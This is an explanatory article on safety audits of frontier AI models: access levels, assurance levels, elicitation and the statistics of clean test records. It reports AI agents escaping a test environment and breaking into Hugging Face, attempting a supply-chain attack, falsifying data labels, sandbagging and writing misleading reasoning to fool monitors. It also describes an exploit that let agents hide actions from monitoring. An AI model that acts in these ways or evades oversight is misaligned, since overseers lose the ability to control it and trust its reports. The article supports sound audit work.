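# White-box and black-box safety audits of AI models, and audits of security against unauthorised access

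## What a safety audit checks, and the kinds of access an auditor can have

In a safety audit of an AI model, people independent of the developer systematically check the developer's claims about the model's safety and the practices behind those claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits cover four families of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. How thoroughly an auditor can examine these risks depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. The usual terms for these levels of access are black-box, grey-box and white-box, and understanding them requires a rough picture of how a model computes.

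### How a language model turns an input into an output

A language model takes text and computes the probability of every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Many tasks can be framed as predicting the next token. In an example from Stanford University teaching slides, a user judges the mood of a sentence by typing it, adding "The sentiment of the sentence is:", and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely next word.

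The software first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that gives the token's position in a space with many dimensions. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* also begins with this idea. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, combines the results and passes new vectors to the next layer. A large model has billions of weights, which training sets and which stay the same whatever the input. The model computes the intermediate results, called activations, afresh for each input.

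At the end of the stack, the model has a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token *i*, the token's probability is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The same loop produces this "chain of thought", though a developer may hide it from users.

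Training a model relies on gradients. The training software gives the model text whose next token is already known and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the correct token was the one with probability 0.67, and 2.41 if it was the one with probability 0.09. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times with more text. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of this process on a finished model. Running a model doesn't require gradients, but anyone who holds the weights can compute them. Auditors mainly want gradients for the input, which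 show how to change the prompt to make a given answer more likely.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test or set of tests, such as giving a model fifty hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for what evaluation reports should contain, distinguishes the evaluation, which is the assessment run on the model, from the audit, which is the formalised, systematic process that an organisation carries out around it. The auditor has to judge how much weight the count of solved exercises deserves, for instance by checking whether the tested version was the one customers get and whether the developer left out a worse result. Brundage and colleagues define an audit broadly, as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and they grade the confidence it can support on four assurance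 levels.

The word "audit" has a stricter meaning in older industries. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the level where the fault would occur, so checking for a system-wide fault requires testing the whole system. They screened 4,259 documents, most of them from database searches in late 2024, and kept 58 on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. These audits had large gaps when measured against the three conditions, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Readers of an AI report labelled an "audit" should therefore check which of the conditions it meets.

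People argue most about the condition of independence. A company's own team carries out an internal audit to improve the product and check that it complies with the rules. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls internal audits important but says that outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent. It presents external audits, carried out by third parties that had no part in building the system, as the remedy. *FLARE-AI* (2026) divides evaluations more finely, into first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent). Under this division, an outside firm working under a developer's contract is a second party, even where the industry calls it a third party.

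### Four kinds of access

The terms "black-box", "white-box" and "grey-box" come from software testing. *The art of software testing*, a 1979 textbook, covered both black-box and white-box tests. A black-box tester checks what a program does with its inputs and ignores the code. White-box testing, which the glossary of the US standards institute NIST covers under *comprehensive testing*, assumes explicit and substantial knowledge of the program's internal structure. Grey-box testing, covered under *focused testing*, assumes some knowledge of it. The comparison with AI models is loose in one respect, because nobody wrote a language model's weights the way people write source code for a program, which other people can read. A tester who has all the weights can experiment on the model but does not yet have an explanation of how it works.

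Suppose a developer claims its new model gives no real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and an auditor has to check the claim.

With **black-box access**, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The auditor gives the model tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network, then tries other wordings, repeat runs and extra tools. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts two further permissions as black-box access: using "helpful-only" versions, which never had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and switching off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Both reduce refusals, which tell the auditor nothing about the model's skill. The written reasoning can also help by showing whether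 a failed attempt came from a refusal or a real limit. But no auditor can try every possible prompt, so even after a long run of failures, some other wording might have worked.

**Grey-box access** adds limited internal information or functions, such as logits, a view of some activations, or restricted fine-tuning, in which the auditor supplies the examples and the developer runs the training on its own computers. If a model produces the one command that would complete a break-in once in a thousand attempts, an auditor who samples a hundred answers has roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. An auditor with the token probabilities can calculate the probability of that command directly, which matters because an attacker may be able to try thousands of times. Fine-tuning the model on worked examples of attacks tests whether a skill that safety training has suppressed comes back after a little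 retraining.

**White-box access** is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to alter the model. The auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to test whether the model's internal state differs between safe and flawed programs even when it answers that both are fine. The auditor can also change activations mid-computation to weaken whatever pattern accompanies a refusal, then run the hacking task again. The auditor can use gradients, rather than guesswork, to guide the search for a prompt that gets past the refusals. Charnock and colleagues argue that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that input-output tests miss entirely.

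**Outside-the-box access** gives an auditor information about how the model was made and is used, through training data, code, logs, internal test results, and conversations with staff. The auditor can learn how much attack code the training data contained, what the developer's own hacking tests found, and whether the safeguards were on during those tests. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who report only results with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once a user got round them. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, may explain a refusal that looked like inability. Outside-the-box access is independent of white-box access, so an auditor may have extensive documentation but only a chat window for testing the model, or the complete weights but no information about the training data.

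### Where the lines fall

The definitions above are common, but writers do not all agree on them, particularly on how to classify fine-tuning. Stephen Casper and colleagues, whose 2024 work is the source of much of this vocabulary, count it as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues cite that work and repeat its definition, but their table of access methods lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. The table counts fine-tuning as white-box only when the auditor also chooses the loss function, the penalty that training reduces. This split makes some sense, because a developer can offer the grey-box kind through an ordinary customer interface, and some do.

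Papers classify other items differently too. Charnock and colleagues treat the raw chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues treat it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also put training data under white-box access, which leaves less in the outside-the-box category. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, do the same with training data, but they define grey-box access quite differently, as access to server logs, system prompts and records of the tools a model used, without the weights. They are concerned with investigations after an incident, and their running example is an invented financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm bought the model from someone else, so it can read every log but cannot look inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need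 Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, turn the boxes into a scale of depth for their experiments, from the output alone to the logits, then the activations of the last layer, and so on back to the first.

None of these schemes is wrong, but "grey-box access" in an audit report could mean access to logits and fine-tuning or to a folder of server logs. An auditor does better to list what the developer gave access to than to use a label such as "grey-box".

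*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches each kind of auditor with its typical access: white-box for a company's internal teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey-box or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and users. Grey-box access looks optimistic for third parties. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice as of December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, usually the same as any customer's.

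External investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the scope was limited to seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The investigators could not query the main model involved, so they did not have even black-box access to it.

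### Behaviour, causes and possession

An audit has to separate three questions: how the model behaves, why it behaves that way, and who can get hold of it. In the cyberattack case, black-box and grey-box tests mostly show whether the model helps. To find out why, an auditor needs the model's internals or training records. The reason affects what to expect later. If someone removes the model's filters, it will probably still fail at hacking if it lacks the skill, but not if a filter was the only thing blocking its answers. Who can get hold of the model depends on storage, passwords, hardware and staff, so testing its answers or activations can't answer that question.

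A safety audit should check who has the model's weights because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A finding that the model is safe as deployed therefore holds only while the developer controls every copy.

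## Deciding which access and how much assurance an audit needs

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. The auditor can work this out by asking what evidence would show the claim to be false and whether that evidence would be in the model's answers, its activations, the training records or on the company's servers. "The model did not help with the attacks we tried" takes much less access to support than "the model cannot help with attacks", and an auditor who can support only the weaker claim should publish that one.

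### From four claims to the access they need

Suppose a developer claims that its public chatbot refuses requests for help with making nerve agents. One helpful answer would refute this, so black-box access is enough if the auditor tests the product that customers get, with the same system prompt and filters. The auditor also has to send many requests. If a fraction p of such requests gets a helpful answer, the chance of seeing no failure in n random requests is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%, so 3,000 refusals in a row are good evidence that fewer than one request in a thousand gets a helpful answer. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on commercial access may keep evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. A larger problem is that attackers reword their requests until something works, rather than choosing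 them at random. The sample also doesn't show what the model would do without its filters.

That last question becomes central if the developer claims that the model lacks the ability to help with nerve agents at all. Brundage and colleagues point out that putting an upper bound on a system's risks depends on testing versions without guardrails. An auditor with black-box access to a helpful-only version, with its filters off, can report finding no sign of the ability. To conclude that the model lacks it, the auditor should at least be able to fine-tune the model, which is grey-box access, and needs time to do it properly. Charnock and colleagues take 20 business days as the minimum, following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests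 or re-run failed ones, so they find mainly the obvious problems. Even a long test leaves some doubt, because a later technique may reveal more ability or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

Good answers count for even less when the claim is that the model is not hiding an aim, since a model with a hidden aim would have a reason to behave well under test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies this kind of covert behaviour, has to assess a version of the claim at OpenAI. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo split it into four parts that evidence can bear on:

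- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Only the part about tests and attacks mainly involves prompting a finished model. For the others, Apollo gets training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, the monitoring systems and what they flagged, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that Apollo wants checkpoints because a tendency to scheme may appear during training and then disappear from view before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. Apollo has some evidence that such tendencies shift. It took checkpoints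 from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, fine-tuned them on synthetic documents, and put them in a scenario where the grader's preference conflicted with the developer's. An earlier checkpoint sided with the grader 40% of the time and a late one 87%. The experiment doesn't show a tendency disappearing before release, since this one grew, but it does show that a single checkpoint can give a poor picture of the run.

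A reasonable minimum for the hidden-aim claim is therefore the raw reasoning, several checkpoints, a view of the activations and the training records. This amounts to grey-box access plus a good deal of outside-the-box access, though white-box access would be better. The audit would still not test for a model that chooses well when to scheme and whose reasoning observers cannot interpret. Apollo expects to find evidence of scheming only if the model chooses badly or observers can interpret its reasoning.

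Access to the model does not help an auditor check the claim that a criminal group cannot steal the weights. The auditor needs a list of every place that holds a copy, the names of the people and programs that can read it, the access logs, interviews with the staff who run the systems, and permission to attempt a break-in. Even then, the auditor cannot show that theft is impossible, only that the defences withstood attackers of a stated skill, which is how the think tank RAND grades security. That finding does not cover better-equipped attackers, copies missing from the list, or employees who might take a bribe next year.

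### The access that Charnock and colleagues recommend

Charnock and colleagues offer three standard packages of access for tests of dangerous abilities, which developers and auditors could use instead of negotiating each item. Each package adds to the one below it.

Access Level 1 combines black-box access, including helpful-only versions and switchable filters, with basic information such as the system prompt and the dual-use topics in the training data. It is suggested for minor updates and for models that pose little risk. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities of output tokens, the responses of the safety filters, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It suits releases with a significant jump in ability. Access Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a loss function the auditor chooses, a detailed breakdown of the training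 data, and the full internal test reports. It is suggested where a decision to release depends on the result, or where privacy tools make this access safe. Audits at Levels 1 and 2 need at least 20 business days, and those at Level 3 need more.

They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably contain any that remain. They also warn against substituting one form of access for another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour, is very hard to find from outside even with the whole training dataset, and extra documents help little if an auditor has only three days to read them. Some substitutions partly work. Token probabilities, for example, save time by reducing the number of samples an auditor needs.

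These packages deal with the model. For risks that arise inside the company, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the developer explain any refusal. The assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They should at least cover the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and whether the models behave as intended.

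### How a sound finding can mislead

An auditor can assess a component correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The developer may have offered its safest system for the audit. A company that builds frontier models, the most capable ones, also has research versions, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The nerve-agent finding could be correct for the chatbot while an internal version with no filters answers everything. Auditors can ask for an inventory of the company's systems and use records of how it used its computing power to help check that inventory.

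A developer may change the configuration after the audit without changing the weights, for example by relaxing a filter, giving the model a new tool or routing some users to a different model at busy times. Auditors should state which configuration they tested and which changes would void the result, and someone has to watch for those changes.

Safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole, and strong controls can keep a worrying model from doing harm. A chat model that refuses harmful requests may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps, each innocent on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found a similar failure when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify the agents' traffic,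 which made the traffic much less likely to be monitored. A test of how well the monitor recognises bad behaviour would have missed this, because the monitor may never have received the traffic.

A product may also be secure while the storage of the model's weights is not. A company can protect its public interface with passwords, rate limits and abuse monitoring but leave its training servers comparatively exposed. If the weights are stolen, the chatbot's 3,000 refusals no longer protect anyone. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

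### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly to tell readers which of these errors an audit has ruled out. AALs are easy to confuse with the Access Levels above, but an AAL grades the confidence an audit can support, which depends only partly on access. Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs in the table "with very high uncertainty", and the forecasts date from January 2026.

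| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with logits, written reasoning and switchable filters; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs and data; incident and decision records; interviews across teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
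| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, given large investments soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

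At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team runs its own tests, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards and interviews a few key people. The auditors can catch dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They largely take the company's word for the rest, so they cannot detect deliberate concealment or systems that the company never mentioned. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

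An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, examines the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, and compares the records of release decisions with the official policy. Statistical signatures of the model's behaviour help confirm that the audited version is the deployed one. These checks can expose sloppiness, cherry-picked results and basic security failures, but they can miss carefully sustained fraud and problems outside the auditor's samples. The work requires accredited organisations, a lead auditor who takes responsibility, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and developer.

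At AAL-3, all of the company's activities are in scope by default. Several accredited auditors monitor its models and use of computing power over years, and someone other than the company pays them. They should detect most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. They could still miss collusion or a compromise of the monitoring.

An AAL-4 audit borrows methods from arms control. Independent teams make unannounced visits, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers, probably with a government involved. The audit should catch even fairly small hidden training runs by a company trying hard to cheat, unless the company uses a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

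An AAL-1 audit is well suited to checking the nerve-agent refusals. Confirming that the ability is missing calls for AAL-2 if sandbagging is a serious possibility. For theft, an AAL-2 audit catches basic failures, but auditors directly verify all the material parts of the company's security only at AAL-3. Doubt about the hidden aim can remain even then, because Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties left at AAL-3. More access to the company cannot fill that gap in the science. The lists of what each level can detect are informed judgements based on precedents in other industries, not measured detection rates.

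### Whether any audit has reached AAL-2

As of early December 2026, no published audit clearly meets the full description of AAL-2, although several meet parts of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope from AAL-2 upwards the most expansive in the existing literature, so it is unsurprising that the first attempts fall short.

The broadest attempt is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. As AAL-2 requires, METR assessed companies rather than a single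 product. But the assessment window was one month, and any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR writes that it did not design the pilot for robust accountability.

Other reviews examined a narrower area in more depth. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring system, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

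The nearest candidate is METR's current work at Anthropic, which Anthropic announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. However, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered only how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take more of what METR learned on trust.

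OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside assessors. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months, long enough for AAL-2 if it goes to plan. It is more doubtful whether the assessors' access is broad enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. AAL-2 calls for interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, so reaching it may depend on whether OpenAI grants those requests. AAL-3, which requires white-box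 access to every model over several years, is still a long way off.

### Whether the extra assurance is worth the cost

On these estimates, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 adds at least several hundred thousand dollars to the cost of an audit. That cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. A new Illinois law will require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that threshold. Suppose the deeper audit costs an extra $600,000 and raises the chance of catching a serious flaw by five percentage points. It pays for itself if the flaw would cost more than $12 million. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The five-point figure is a guess, and it can't be measured from the pilots because nobody ran a shallower audit of the same systems for comparison.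 The pilots do show that one or two people with internal access can find serious and previously unknown flaws in three weeks.

Time and skilled people are harder to find than money. The developer's engineers and lawyers have to support the audit, a long test may delay a release, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the auditors test the wrong version. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the burden to fall more on the evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and those that can may have to take staff off other tests.

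Some of these costs should fall with practice. In August 2026 AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the weights. According to the pilot's technical paper, as reported by MINT Research, the extra computing was under 5%, a figure from the chip maker Nvidia's measurements, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Standard contracts would reduce that expense. Reviews of a training run can also take place during the training, so they need not delay a release.

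A more serious worry is that a deeper audit might create confidence without providing much assurance. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell has seen small teams find real faults in the areas they had time to reach but leave the rest unexamined. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that a market of auditors will spend enough time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their loan packages, and took their business to a more compliant agency if one refused the top grade. These are good reasons to distrust a broad conclusion from a thin audit or a hand-picked auditor, but not to prefer a shallower audit, which would examine less and could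 be paid for by the same company.

Auditors are scarce, so it makes sense to limit how many audits go into depth. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that released a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. An auditor with a fixed budget can also examine some claims more deeply than others. If a chatbot already has thousands of recorded refusals, another month is better spent on the internal agents or the storage of the weights, which perhaps no outsider has examined.

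## Auditing a model through its inputs and outputs

In a black-box audit, the auditor gives a model questions and tasks and draws conclusions from its answers, actions and, where the developer supplies it, written reasoning. Auditors do much of the work before testing begins, because an auditor who tests the wrong version, or sets the pass mark after seeing the scores, cannot fix the audit later.

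### Setting up the test

The auditor begins by writing down a threat and a pass mark. An auditor can test the claim that a person with no hacking experience could not use the public product to break into a small company's network within a week, but no result could refute the claim that a model is "safe for cybersecurity". The pass mark should give the number of tasks, the attempts and computing power allowed for each, the score that would count against the claim, and how runs that go wrong will be treated. It also helps to state what the audit leaves out. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, and stated that it was not assessing the model's alignment or its compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

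The auditor then has to confirm that the model under test is the one people use. This requires recording the exact version, system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning setting, since a mistake in any of them can change the score. OpenAI revised the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on its new flagship model, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests. Even if the tested model matches the one in use at first, the two can later differ. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automated monitoring of the public interface for changes in behaviour.

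Auditors can also compare the two versions by a statistical signature, a pattern of answers that differs from one model to another. The auditor picks prompts to which the model gives varying answers, such as a request to call a coin toss, because most models answer an obvious question the same way. The auditor then sends each prompt many times to both the audited version and the public product. Suppose the audited version calls heads 620 times in 1,000 and the product 550 times. Two identical models would differ by that much in fewer than two comparisons out of a thousand, so something has probably changed, though it may only be the system prompt. An auditor who compares fifty prompts needs a stricter cut-off, because chance alone will make a few of the gaps look odd. The requests should come from an ordinary customer account, so that the developer can't recognise them and send them to a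 better-behaved model. A match is good evidence that the versions are the same, but not proof, because a change that affects only rare prompts would leave the signature as it was.

The auditor should ask for versions with the safeguards on and off, to test both what a customer can get and what someone who got round the safeguards could do. OpenAI gave outside testers in cybersecurity and biology both versions, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Readers need to know which version produced a result. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests in which the model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared, but the tests left out the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

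Tests under such conditions can endanger outsiders. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes unusual data transfers that AISI noticed out of its systems on 28 July 2026. AISI was running hacking tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. The technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a real open-source project. It was attempting a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. An auditor who switches safeguards off should therefore use a closed network, or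 at least have live monitoring and someone ready to stop the run.

### Getting the model to do its best

A low score may reflect the auditor's effort rather than the model's limits. To test for hacking skill, the auditor should give the model clear instructions, the tools an attacker would have, and software that lets it work through many steps. The auditor should also read the records of failed runs. AISI reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a capable model look incapable.

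Success rates also depend on the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The 65% figure is relevant to an attacker who can check each result and try again, while the 10% figure is relevant to someone who relies on a single answer. Gray Swan, a security firm, used repeated attempts to test whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

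Evaluators often set the limit on computing power too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how scores changed as models processed more tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking problems were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model could finish a simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

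A fixed computing budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so weak elicitation tends to miss the abilities that worry auditors most. A score that is still climbing when the budget runs out is a sign of this problem. The auditor should plot the score against the budget and keep raising the budget until the curve flattens, or else report the result as a lower bound. Extra computing does not always help. On a health benchmark, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget, perhaps because a model can check its own code by running it but cannot check medical advice that way. Large budgets can also use many tokens, since a single attempt at each of 78 hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 3.9 billion.

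### Running and grading the tests

Capability tests work best when the answer is easy to check. In AISI's hacking tests, the model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network, so software can score thousands of runs.

Tests of behaviour are harder to script, so auditors use other models to run them. OpenAI's automated attackers converse with the model and change tactics in response to its answers. If an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model produce that turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Replayed tasks resemble actual use more closely than invented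 puzzles do, although OpenAI's employees may not use the model as customers will.

Experts can look for dangers that nobody thought to include in a scripted test. OpenAI had biologists try their own scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model, then score how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Red-teamers instead try to break the safeguards. Both kinds of testing are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so they are better for finding a problem than for estimating how often it occurs.

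If the developer supplies the model's written reasoning, the auditor should read it alongside the model's actions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that this had let outside assessors identify cases of sandbagging or scheming that might not be visible otherwise. Reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour has since become weaker evidence that there was none, because at least one model, Astra, can often control what it writes there. Among reasoning passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra was asked a history question and told to think about something else, it filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

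Graders also make mistakes, whether they are people, programs or other models. In one of its tests, OpenAI hand-checked the cases where a monitor seemed to have missed something in the reasoning, and found that most were mismatches between the monitor and the grader rather than hidden reasoning. An auditor should hand-check a random sample of both passes and failures, and report the grader's error rate with the score.

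### How much a clean record proves

An auditor who finds no failures still has to say how high the failure rate could be. Setting the formula from the nerve-agent example, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p is about 3/n**. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would find no failures less than 5% of the time.

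If a model completes 1,000 test trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million similar requests would produce 30,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

Apollo Research's tests of Astra show why the number of trials matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo then ran 20,000 trials with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, and found no falsification. The upper bound on the failure rate for that version of the task is 0.015%, or 1,500 failures in 10 million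 runs.

The rule assumes independent trials. An auditor who runs ten prompts a hundred times each has 1,000 answers, but if failure depends mainly on the prompt, the evidence is closer to that from ten independent trials, which would give a bound of about 26%. The bound also rises if the grader misses failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean trials is about 0.375% instead of 0.3%.

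A larger difficulty is that the bound holds only for requests like those in the test. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and watched for attacks on outside targets. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An auditor who had tried only the explicit wording would have calculated an upper bound of about 1.3%, but the rate under the vaguer wording was more than nine times that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings of the test. Auditors can sample from real traffic, vary the wording and report a separate bound for each type of request, but attackers will still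 look for types that the auditors did not test.

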